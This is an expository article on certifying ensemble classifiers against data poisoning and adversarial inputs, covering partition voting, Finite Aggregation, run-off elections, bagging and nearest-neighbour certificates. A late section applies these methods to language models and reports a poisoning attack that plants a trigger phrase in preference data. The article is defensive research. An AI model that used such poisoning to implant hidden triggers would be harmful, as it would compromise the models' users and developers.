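# White-box and black-box certification of ensemble classifiers

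## What an ensemble certificate promises and what the certifier may know

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, usually after training on labelled examples. An ensemble classifier passes the input to several models, called base classifiers, and returns the class with the most votes. Statisticians have long combined models in this way to improve accuracy. Voting also helps against deliberate attacks, because an attacker who can influence only a few votes cannot change the result when the winning class has a large lead. A robustness certificate is a proof, available in some cases, of how much interference the result will survive.

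How much a certificate covers depends on the ensemble and on what the certifier knows about it. A black-box certificate uses only the outputs of the base classifiers and is valid for any base classifiers. A white-box certificate also uses their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), their training procedure or their structure. A gray-box certificate is between the two, since it relies on one general fact about the architecture but on none of the learned parameters.

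### Attacks on training data and attacks on inputs

Poisoning attacks corrupt the data before training. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) defend against them by training each base classifier on its own disjoint part of the data, so that one bad example can affect only one vote. They measure an attack by the number of examples the attacker inserts or deletes. On that scale an altered image counts twice, as a deletion followed by an insertion. A label flip, which changes only an example's label, would also count twice, but defences built for label flips count it once. A certificate for 100 insertions and deletions and a certificate for 100 label flips therefore cover attacks of different sizes.

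Evasion attacks alter the input at test time and leave training unchanged. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe the usual attacker as one who may replace an input with any other within a fixed distance of it. That distance may be Euclidean (ℓ2) or the largest change to any single coordinate (ℓ∞). For binary features, the natural measure is the number of changed coordinates (ℓ0). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate the scale with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 100 pixels by 25 each.

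Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and every parameter. A black-box certificate holds against that attacker too, since "black-box" means only that the certifier lacks this knowledge.

### How a single model can form an ensemble

One large family of certified ensembles needs only one trained model. Cohen and colleagues take a base classifier $f$, add random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the input $x$ over and over, and return the class that $f$ names most often:

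$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big).$$

The smoothed classifier $g$ takes a vote over the predictions of $f$ on noisy copies of the input, with one vote per copy. Equivalently, each fixed draw of noise $\varepsilon$ defines a classifier $x \mapsto f(x+\varepsilon)$, and $g$ is the vote of all these classifiers. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes ensembles that arise from randomly perturbing the input to a base classifier.

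With Gaussian noise the number of voters is infinite, so in practice a program samples them. Lee and colleagues drew 100,000 random copies of the input for their neural networks and computed a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote at 99.9% confidence. The randomness can instead go into the training data. Levine and Feizi describe their partition ensemble as a deterministic variant of such a scheme, in which each base classifier is trained on only one part of the training set.

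### What the guarantee covers

In Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a certificate is a yes-or-no rule. A "yes" for the input $x$ at attack size $r$ means that no permitted change alters the prediction:

$$\mathrm{cert}_r(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \text{ for every } \tilde{x} \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x.$$

For poisoning, the same statement applies with altered training sets in place of altered inputs. A certificate is sound if every "yes" is correct. After a "no", the prediction may be fragile, or it may be stable but the method is too weak to prove it.

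The certified radius is the largest attack size that the certificate covers for one test input. The true radius, the largest attack size that the prediction survives, can be much bigger. A sound certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius, and an exact certificate gives the true radius. When a certificate is based on sampled votes, an unlucky sample can lead to a false certification. Li and colleagues call these certificates probabilistic and require the chance of such an error to stay below a preset limit, such as 0.1%.

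A certificate establishes only that an ensemble's answer stays the same under every attack in range, and that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and that carry a certificate at a given attack size. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers was right on 67% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. It classified another 18% of the images correctly but without a certificate at that distance. The two percentages do not show how many of those images an attacker could make it misclassify.

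Certified accuracy is pessimistic in another way when the threat is poisoning. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full budget separately against each test image. A real attacker must choose one poisoned training set for all of them, and the changes that would make one prediction wrong may not affect another.

### The worst case over every model that fits

Suppose eleven base classifiers, each trained on its own part of the data, vote seven to four for "cat" over "dog", and an attacker can flip training labels. One switched vote leaves "cat" ahead six to five, but a second makes "dog" win. A certifier who sees only the votes must assume that one flipped label could switch any base classifier, since some training procedure might behave that way, and so can certify only one flip. Now suppose the certifier examines the seven models that voted "cat" and finds that switching any of them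 takes at least 20 flipped labels in its own part. The attacker then needs at least 40 flips to change the result, so the certificate for the same ensemble covers 39.

The same reasoning underlies black-box certificates in general. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, state it for smoothed classifiers. Let $h$ be the real base classifier, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all classifiers that would have produced the same observed outputs. The certifier cannot tell which member of $\mathcal{G}$ is $h$, and so has to find the member on which an attack does the most damage. If $p_g(\tilde{x})$ stands for the share of votes that the original winner keeps at the altered input $\tilde{x}$ when the base classifier is $g$, the guaranteed share is

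$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \min_{\tilde{x}} \; p_g(\tilde{x}),$$

and the prediction is safe if this exceeds one half. Any further fact about $h$ strikes some candidates from the list. What remains is a smaller set $\mathcal{G}' \subseteq \mathcal{G}$ that still contains $h$, and a minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower. The best provable radius therefore grows or stays where it was.

White-box knowledge does not strengthen the certificate if the candidates it rules out were not the ones that set the worst case, or if the real model is as fragile as the worst case assumes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the training data was split into more, smaller parts, the white-box certificate eventually matched the black-box one, because flipping a single label really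 could change a vote.

A better proof alone cannot always increase the certified radius. For Gaussian smoothing, Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation larger than their certified radius, some base classifier fits the known bounds on the vote shares but has a smoothed prediction that changes. Certifying a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier therefore requires more information about it, such as tighter bounds on the vote shares.

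The choice matters because a certifier with only the votes gets larger guarantees mainly by adding base classifiers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi raised the attack size certified for half the test images from 448 to 509 insertions or deletions by going from 1,200 to 3,000 base classifiers, but accuracy fell from 95.85% to 93.36%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used knowledge of very wide neural networks to certify a median of 219 label flips with 10 base classifiers, against 173 with 1,000.

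### What a certifier can learn

A certifier can collect more outputs without inspecting the model's internals. Ettedgui and colleagues probe the base classifier with several kinds of noise in addition to the one that the smoothed classifier uses for its votes. Each measured vote share adds a condition that every candidate in $\mathcal{G}$ must meet, and since the probing happens only at certification time, the smoothed classifier loses no accuracy. They prove that enough probes bring the certificate as close as desired to the one that full knowledge of the classifier would give, but the number of noise distributions their general construction needs grows exponentially with the input dimension. Working from outputs is appealing because an outsider can do it. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies when a third party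 could certify a predictor by querying its labels, without relying on knowledge of the algorithm that produced it.

Knowing one fact about the architecture can nearly double the average certified radius. Lee and colleagues converted the MNIST digits to black and white and classified each image by a vote over a neural network's predictions on copies with randomly flipped pixels. Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel and rounding to 0 or 1 produces the same randomness. A certifier who knows about the rounding can rule out all base classifiers that react to the unrounded values, without inspecting the network's parameters, while one who ignores it has to allow for them. For the same trained model, using this fact raised the average certified radius from 1.799 to 3.456 changed pixels, and certified accuracy at two changed pixels from 0.557 to 0.774.

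Even the better figure was well below the exact certified accuracy, which Lee and colleagues computed by trying every possible change of one or two pixels. The exact value was 0.954 at one pixel, where their certificate gave 0.921, and 0.926 at two pixels, where it gave 0.774. The search used only the classifier's outputs, so in principle more queries would have closed the gap. But the number of queries grows quickly with the number of pixels changed, because a 784-pixel MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels to try and about 80 million triples.

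Full access means access to the parameters and, if the threat is poisoning, the training procedure, because the effect of a flipped label depends on how training turns data into parameters. A certifier can then work out how many flips each base classifier withstands before its vote switches to a given other class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues build their ensemble certificate from these numbers. For changes to a neural network's test input, the certifier instead needs the smallest lead that the winning class keeps over any rival within the permitted distance. Li and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-complete, which makes exact answers impractical for networks of common size.

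### When the better-informed certificate is the weaker one

Extra knowledge never worsens the best bound a certifier could prove, but in practice the certifier gets only what an algorithm can compute in reasonable time. White-box methods for large networks usually replace the exact problem with an easier, conservative relaxation, and Li and colleagues judge these relaxations typically too loose. A general fix is unlikely because, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. White-box bounds against poisoning can also be too loose. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that one method, which tracks the range of parameter values that corrupted training could produce, gives bounds that become vacuous within a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes.

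A black-box certificate can give higher certified accuracy than a white-box one. On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 56.08% for randomized smoothing and 35.0% for a white-box verification method. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different networks, and a low figure can result from a fragile network as easily as from a loose bound. Smoothing also needed 2,000 passes through the network per image, compared with one for the white-box method.

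If both certificates apply to the same classifier, one can compute both and keep the larger radius, which is valid because each certificate is sound. If both rely on sampling, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. The two ImageNet results can't be combined this way because one certifies a smoothed classifier and the other an unsmoothed network.

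## Partition voting with opaque base classifiers

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) computes its certificate from the vote counts alone, so the base classifiers, each trained on its own part of the data, can be deep networks too complex to analyse. For the certificate to hold, Levine and Feizi had to restrict how examples are assigned to parts and how training uses them.

### From training examples to votes

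A hash function $h$ maps each training example to an integer, and the example goes into part $i$ if that integer leaves remainder $i$ when divided by $k$, the number of parts. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. The integer must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's position in a list, an attacker could insert one image at the top, shift every later image into a different part, and so change the training sets of all $k$ base classifiers.

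Training must be deterministic, so that an untouched part always yields the same base classifier. Neural networks normally start from random weights and process their examples in random order. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the base classifiers' outputs less correlated.

If two classes tie for the most votes at test time, the one with the smaller index wins.

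A semi-supervised variant called SS-DPA is designed for attackers who can only flip labels. Because the images can be trusted, each base classifier learns from all the training images but only from the labels in its own part. To reduce computation, Levine and Feizi train one feature extractor on the unlabelled images and share it among all the base classifiers. Instead of hashing the images, they sort them and assign every $k$-th image to the same part, which makes the parts almost equal in size. The ordering is safe because this attacker cannot add or remove images.

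### Half the vote gap

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and suppose the attacker makes $r$ insertions or deletions. These reach at most $r$ parts, so at most $r$ votes change. The worst outcome is that all $r$ votes move from $c$ to one rival $c'$, which leaves $c$ with $n_c - r$ votes and the rival with $n_{c'} + r$. The winner survives if

$$n_c - r \;\ge\; n_{c'} + r + \mathbb{1}[c' < c],$$

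where the last term is 1 if the rival has the smaller index and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for $r$ and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius:

$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The same formula holds for SS-DPA, with label flips in place of insertions and deletions.

Suppose eleven base classifiers vote eight to three for "cat" over "dog". Half the gap of 5 is 2.5, so the certificate covers 2 changes. After two switched votes "cat" still leads six to five, and after a third it loses five to six. The tie rule makes no difference because eleven votes for two classes cannot tie. With ten base classifiers and a vote of seven to three, two switches produce a tie, so the certificate covers 2 changes if "cat" has the smaller index and only 1 if "dog" does.

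The vote gap cannot exceed $k$, the number of parts, so the certified radius cannot exceed $k/2$. With 10 parts the radius is at most 5 changes, and with 1,000 parts it is at most 500, even if every base classifier votes for the same class and changing any one vote would take thousands of poisoned examples. This bound relies on the unit-cost assumption that one change to a part can change its vote arbitrarily. EnsembleCert, the white-box method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, does not make this assumption.

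No one can improve the formula without knowing more about the base classifiers. Each one might copy the label of the most similar training image in its part. Flipping that label would switch its vote to any class the attacker chooses, so three flips, one in each of three parts that voted "cat", would overturn the eight-to-three vote. A certifier who sees only the votes cannot rule out such classifiers and so cannot certify the prediction against three flips. For insertions and deletions, the training procedure might produce the observed vote when run on the exact clean part and "dog" when run on any other data. Deleting one example from each of three "cat" parts would then also overturn the vote.

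Levine and Feizi built a real ensemble for which the formula is exact. It distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s using 13,007 training images, and each base classifier received a single label. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels. A base classifier gives the test image the label of its one training image if both fall in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Because each flip reverses a vote, 5,953 well-chosen flips would change the answer, so inspecting the base classifiers could not raise the certificate.

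### When the ceiling is the limit

Adding parts raises the largest attack size that can be certified but leaves each base classifier with less training data. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show that this tradeoff differs with and without trusted features. The medians below are the attack sizes at which certified accuracy is 50%, counted in insertions and deletions for DPA and in label flips for SS-DPA.

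| Parts | Ceiling | DPA median | DPA accuracy | SS-DPA median | SS-DPA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 9 | 70.16% | 25 | 90.89% |
| 250 | 125 | 5 | 55.65% | 124 | 90.33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | none | 44.52% | 392 | 89.02% |

A DPA base classifier trained on a thousandth of CIFAR-10 (50 images) is right 23.20% of the time. The votes are spread across classes, and the ensemble gets fewer than half the test images right, so it has no median certified robustness. With shared features, a base classifier with the same number of labels is right 75.83% of the time.

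For SS-DPA with 50 or 250 parts, the median is at the ceiling or one flip below it. The base classifiers are already almost unanimous on the typical image, so a stronger majority could raise the median by at most one flip. Using more parts would help, and so would proving that it takes more than one flip to change a vote. In the DPA columns, the medians are far below the ceiling, mainly because the base classifiers disagree.

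### Finite Aggregation

Plain partition voting counts every poisoned example as if it turned a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival. Some examples can do less damage, because the base classifier trained on them already votes for the rival or for a third class. With disjoint parts, this doesn't improve the certificate, since the attacker can choose parts whose classifiers voted for the winner. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the parts overlap so that the attacker has fewer ideal targets.

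The method splits the data into $kd$ small parts and sends each part to $d$ of $kd$ base classifiers. Each base classifier trains on about $1/k$ of the data, as in DPA with $k$ parts, but one poisoned example reaches $d$ base classifiers instead of one. The certificate assumes that all $d$ switch their votes to the rival. Each switch reduces the winner's lead by 2 if the base classifier had voted for the winner, by 1 if it had voted for a third class, and by 0 if it had voted for the rival. The certifier adds up these reductions for each part and ranks the parts by their totals. The radius is the largest number of top-ranked parts whose combined total cannot overturn the lead. This calculation requires only the votes and a record of which parts went to which base classifiers.

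For the same set of votes the result is never worse than half the gap, since no small part can do more than the full damage that DPA assumes. How much better it can be follows from an average. Let $m$ be the winner's lead over the rival as a share of all votes. The average small part can reduce the lead by $d(1+m)$ votes, and an attacker who picks the worst parts does at least that well. The lead is $kdm$ votes, so the certified radius satisfies

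$$r \;\le\; \frac{km}{1+m}, \qquad \text{against } \frac{km}{2} \text{ for plain partition voting, before rounding.}$$

If $k = 11$ and eight elevenths of the votes go to "cat" and the rest to "dog", the limits are 3.4 and 2.5, so overlap could raise the certificate from 2 changes to at most 3. A unanimous vote gives $m = 1$ and makes both limits equal to $k/2$, so Finite Aggregation has the same ceiling as DPA.

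Wang and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The CIFAR-10 gain, from 46.44% to 50.31% at ten changes, took 32 times as many base classifiers. To isolate the effect of the certificate, they also applied both formulas to the same votes. With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, the new formula gave a larger radius for 37.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and among those the average increase was 1.18 changes.

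The gains shrink for large attacks, as the limit above predicts. For DPA with 1,200 parts to certify an MNIST image against 500 changes, the winning class must lead by at least 83% of the votes, and overlap can then extend the radius by at most 9%. In later experiments, Finite Aggregation with $d = 32$ certified 31.09% of MNIST images at this attack size, slightly fewer than plain DPA's 32.42%.

### Run-Off Election

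A majority vote ignores how a base classifier ranks the leading classes if its top class is not one of them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this information in a second round of voting. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every base classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. The certificate is still black-box because the method uses the classifiers' class scores but not their parameters.

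In an example with seven base classifiers, one poisoned training example is enough to change the majority answer from "cat" to "dog". In a run-off between the two, a base classifier whose first choice was neither animal adds to the lead of "cat" because it scores "cat" above "dog". The attacker then needs at least two poisoned examples.

The certificate has to cover more routes to success than the majority-vote certificate does. An attacker can knock the winner out in the first round by lifting two other classes above it. Moving a vote from the winner to one of these classes reduces the winner's lead over that class by 2 and its lead over the other class by 1. If the leads are $i$ and $j$, both at least 2, the number of poisoned examples needed is

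$$D(i,j) = 1 + \min\{D(i-2,\,j-1),\; D(i-1,\,j-2)\},$$

and a program can fill in a table of these values starting from the smallest leads. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the winner in the run-off and make another class beat it there. If that class was not already the runner-up, it must first overtake the runner-up, so the attacker may have to take votes away from the winner's closest competitor. The certifier computes the cost of each route and keeps the cheapest. Since the run-off has only $k$ votes, the ceiling of $k/2$ remains.

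In *Run-Off Election*, adding the run-off to plain DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on GTSRB. The run-off needs no extra training. The 250 base classifiers for CIFAR-10 took about 3 hours to train on one GPU, against 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$. Certified accuracy sometimes fell slightly for small attacks, because the second round also counts votes from base classifiers that are unreliable on the image.

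The same work reports a much larger improvement on CIFAR-10, 27.68 points over Finite Aggregation, but this comes mainly from training 32 networks on each of the 50 parts and averaging their scores before voting, rather than from the run-off. That ensemble certified 46.95% of test images at 20 changes with an ordinary majority vote and 47.61% with the run-off. With 16 networks per part, the majority vote certified only 25.97%. Doubling the number of networks made hardly any difference on GTSRB, so the CIFAR-10 result may not generalise.

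### Random subsamples

Bagging, an older way of building ensembles, trains each base classifier on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. If the samples are small, most contain no poisoned example. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) used this fact in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* to derive a certificate that holds for any learning algorithm. They proved that, given the bounds on the vote shares, nobody can certify a larger attack without assumptions about the algorithm. With 1,000 base classifiers trained on 100 MNIST examples each, they certified 91.1% of test images against an attacker who modifies, deletes or inserts 100 training examples.

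This certificate is also limited in size. If the attacker only modifies examples, it covers at most 414 modifications for samples of 100 from MNIST's 60,000 images, even with a unanimous vote. The certificate is also probabilistic. Wang and colleagues note that DPA certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 images at 10 poisoned examples, while methods based on random samples certified less than 40% and had an error rate of 0.1%. The threat models differ somewhat, so the comparison is approximate.

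Votes alone can also be used to calculate how many predictions a single poisoned training set could change at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute this number by integer programming in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. This collective guarantee is stronger than one that lets the attacker poison the training set differently for each test image, but the difference can be slight for very small attacks. For DPA with 50 parts on CIFAR-10 and a single change to the training set, Wang and colleagues found a guaranteed accuracy of 68.79% with the collective guarantee and 67.85% with the per-image one.

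### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these methods stay within a small factor of one another. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) offers a reason that also bears on how much a white-box certificate could add. It proposes that the amount of poison a task can tolerate depends on how much clean data it takes to learn. Under this conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly with some fixed probability, then no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than $\Theta(N/n)$ poisoned ones on that input, where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

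The argument for the conjecture supposes that two data distributions are both plausible but call for different answers on the same input. They differ by a total variation distance $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A learner must tell them apart to answer correctly, and doing so with confidence $\tau$ takes at least $\tau/\delta$ examples. An attacker can make a training set from one distribution look exactly like a training set from the other by changing an average of $\delta N$ of its $N$ examples. A smaller $\delta$ therefore raises the minimum number of examples needed to learn the task and lowers the average number an attacker has to change by the same factor. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for classes that follow Gaussian distributions of equal spread and for two simpler tasks. One of these is pure memorisation, in which one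 input's label gives no information about any other's. The conjecture remains unproven for real image data.

If it is true, DPA is optimal up to a constant. If DPA divides the data into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each, and the best learner gives the right class a fixed lead on parts of that size, then half the vote gap is a fixed fraction of $N/n$, which is the most any defence could tolerate, up to a constant factor.

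The number of parts therefore determines how much a white-box certificate could improve on a black-box one. Suppose that for some CIFAR-10 image the best learner needs 500 of the 50,000 training examples. The conjectured limit is then on the order of 100 changes. An ensemble with 100 parts can certify up to 50 changes from its votes alone, so knowledge of the base classifiers could improve on that only by a constant factor. An ensemble with 10 parts can certify at most 5, about a twentieth of the limit, although each base classifier has ten times the data it needs and its prediction may be very hard to change. Under the conjecture, a white-box certificate for this ensemble could in principle be much larger, without the loss of accuracy that more parts would bring.

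Even at the best number of parts, white-box methods could still improve certificates if the conjecture is true. Its constant is unknown, so a certificate that covered three times as many changes would be compatible with it. The conjecture also assumes an attacker who can insert and delete examples and who knows the true distribution, so the limit may not apply to certificates against a weaker attacker who can only flip labels. Finally, the limit is an average over random training sets, and the particular training set being certified may be more robust than most.

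The limit applies to each test input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this may overestimate the power of attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, since they must use the same poisoned data to cause errors on many inputs.

One defence, based on nearest neighbours, seemed to contradict the conjecture because it tolerated far more poison than DPA when low accuracy on clean data was acceptable. If the conjecture holds, such a defence must contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues extracted one, a nearest-neighbour rule on the same hand-designed image features, and DPA reached similar robustness when they used it for the base classifiers. They also trained the usual networks with stronger data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. At similar certified accuracy,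 DPA then tolerated about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. Both gains are larger than those from adding overlap or a run-off to plain DPA, and they required no new certificate.

In practice, the ratio $N/n$ also indicates how many base classifiers an ensemble can have before accuracy suffers. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found support for this on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, and training 16 networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-width network. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took longer with the 16 networks, at 77.9 seconds compared with 13.6 for the single network.

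### Certificates for generated text

Because partition voting does not depend on the internals of the base classifiers, it extends to models far too large for current white-box methods against poisoning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply it to language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They fine-tune a copy of the model on each part of the data and have the copies vote on every token.

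A changed token alters the context for all later tokens, so a certificate for the tenth token does not hold if the third can change. Using the smallest radius over all positions solves this problem. An attacker who stays within that radius cannot change the first token, so the context for the second stays the same and the second cannot change either, and so on through the last token.

Many changes to a text model's output are harmless, and a user may care only that the model never produces a particular output. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also compute how many changes it takes to make a named token win. Suppose eight base classifiers vote for "cat", three for "dog" and none for "fox". Three changes can make "dog" win, but "fox" needs five if "cat" wins ties, because it starts with no votes. Their algorithm finds this number by repeatedly moving a vote from whichever token is in the lead to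 the target.

In their largest test, the model had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. The median certified radius against a switch to any other valid tool call was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training data, just below the maximum of 250. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. One answer took 150 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though running enough GPUs in parallel would remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

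Free-form answers proved much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on human preferences between helpful and harmless answers, splitting the data into 20 parts, which limited certification to at most 10 changes. On Gemma2-2B, a majority vote certified the first token of the answer against nine changes for only 9.6% of prompts, while a run-off raised this to 42.4%. Even with the run-off, the certified opening at nine changes averaged at most 1.3 tokens on each of the three models.

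They also attacked the ensembles directly, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject. In the most successful attack, the trigger worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.73% of the time on the ensemble. With that much poison, almost every part must have contained some, so the certificate guaranteed nothing, yet the attack failed to change most of the votes. Shorter training may explain some of the difference, since each of the ensemble's 20 models trained for 250 steps and the single model trained for 5,000. But the result is consistent with the suspicion that one bad example is seldom enough to change a model's vote.

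## Counting how many training changes each base model withstands

Half the vote gap is the best certificate available from the votes alone, but it assumes that one changed training example could flip any base classifier's vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, named this the unit-cost assumption and replaced it with a separate perturbation cost for each base classifier. They expected the assumption to be most pessimistic for models with strong inductive biases (built-in preferences for certain kinds of solution), since one example has a limited effect on such models.

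### Majority votes as medians

Their main subject was regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a house price. An ensemble of such models can return the median of their predictions. To prove that the median stays at or below a limit $\xi$, a certifier only needs to count how many base models predict at most $\xi$. Each prediction acts as a vote for "at most $\xi$" or "above $\xi$". With an odd number of base models, the median exceeds $\xi$ exactly when most vote "above".

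When an odd number of voters choose between two classes labeled −1 and +1, the majority class is the median vote. A theorem about pushing a median past a limit therefore also applies to overturning a majority.

Let $T$ be the odd number of base classifiers and $m$ the number that vote for the winner. The winner needs $\lceil T/2 \rceil$ votes to survive, so an attacker has to switch

$$s = m - \lceil T/2 \rceil + 1$$

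of its voters. For the vote of eight to three, $s = 8 - 6 + 1 = 3$. If every switch costs one training change, the certificate is $s - 1 = 2$, the same as half the vote gap.

### The cheapest way to overturn a vote

Now let each of the $m$ majority voters have its own perturbation cost, and sort the costs so that $r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots \le r_{(m)}$. With disjoint parts, the cheapest successful attack switches the $s$ voters with the lowest costs, and the certificate is one change less:

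$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{s} r_{(i)} - 1.$$

Suppose the eight "cat" voters take 1, 4, 6, 9, 9, 12, 15 and 20 training changes to switch. Switching three of them takes at least $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$ changes, so the certificate rises from 2 to 10. A simpler bound that adds up only the first two switches would certify 5, because it leaves out the five further changes that would still not switch the third voter.

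The five largest costs do not affect the certificate, which would be 10 whether they were all 6 or all 6,000. If three of the eight voters had a cost of 1, the certificate would drop back to 2, however robust the other five were. An ensemble therefore gains from this analysis only if fewer than $s$ of its majority voters are fragile. That is more likely when the winner has a large lead, because $s$ is then larger.

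With two classes, the certificate is exact if the certifier knows exactly how many training changes it takes to switch each base model's vote, since the attacker can independently make the three switches that need the fewest changes. If the certifier has only lower bounds on these numbers, the certificate is still sound. With more classes, choosing the switches that need the fewest changes is not enough. Moving a "cat" vote to "fox" may take fewer changes than moving it to "dog", but it closes the gap between "cat" and "dog" by only one vote instead of two. Mohgaonkar and colleagues handle that choice with a knapsack calculation. They present EnsembleCert as the first white-box certification framework for partition ensembles, although Hammoudeh and Lowd's weighted certificate had already used knowledge of the base classifiers for two classes.

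### Costs from nearest neighbours

For most learning algorithms, nobody knows an efficient way to compute how many insertions and deletions a model withstands. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception. They store the training set, find the $k$ stored examples closest to the test input and return the most common label among them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, pointed out that this is already a majority vote among the neighbours. An example inserted near the test input replaces one neighbour, and a deleted neighbour is replaced by the next closest example. Either way only one vote changes, so half the gap between the top two labels' vote counts is a certified radius, and adding one to that radius gives a perturbation cost.

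Training examples at equal distances from the test input could invalidate this argument, because an attacker might influence which of them count as neighbours. Jia and colleagues therefore rank tied examples by a hash of their features and label, so that poisoned examples cannot alter the order of the clean ones.

The number of voters can be very large because adding a neighbour requires no training. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their method can certify against at most just under 2,500 poisoned examples. They allow the attacker to insert, delete and modify examples. A modification replaces only one neighbour, whereas in DPA it can move an example from one part to another and so affect two base classifiers.

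In another variant tested, every training example within a fixed distance of the test input votes. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples, its certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points above that of bagging and 40.8 points above that of DPA. The comparison with DPA is less informative than it looks, because DPA's 2,500-part ensemble could certify at most about 625 modifications if each one can corrupt two votes.

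Certifying test images in groups accounted for 15.1 points of the fixed-distance variant's accuracy at that attack size. The images in a group all have different predicted classes. Each training example has only one label, so deleting it can take a vote from the winning class of only one image in the group. An attacker with enough deletions to overturn any one prediction may not have enough to overturn them all.

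Hammoudeh and Lowd roughly doubled the fixed-distance certificate for an attacker who makes one insertion or deletion at a time. If eight neighbours vote "cat" and three vote "dog", an inserted "dog" example adds a vote without removing a "cat" vote. After four insertions, "cat" still leads eight to seven, so the certificate covers four changes. Jia and colleagues' formula certifies only two because it allows each poisoned example to add one vote and remove another.

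### Why splitting a nearest-neighbour model roughly halves its certificate

Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that nearest-neighbour models are a poor choice of base classifier for a weighted ensemble, even though we know how many training changes each one withstands. A single nearest-neighbour model trained on all the data would usually have a larger certificate than the ensemble.

In one example, a model has 1,111 neighbours, of which 803 vote "cat" and 308 vote "dog". "Cat" keeps its majority with 556 votes, so the model withstands $803 - 556 = 247$ changes. An ensemble instead divides the training data into 11 parts and gives each part a model with 101 neighbours. If the neighbours divide evenly, each model has 73 "cat" votes and 28 "dog" votes, and switching its prediction takes 23 changes. All 11 models predict "cat", but the attacker has to switch only six, which takes $6 \times 23 = 138$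 changes. The ensemble's certificate is therefore 137, or 55% of the single model's.

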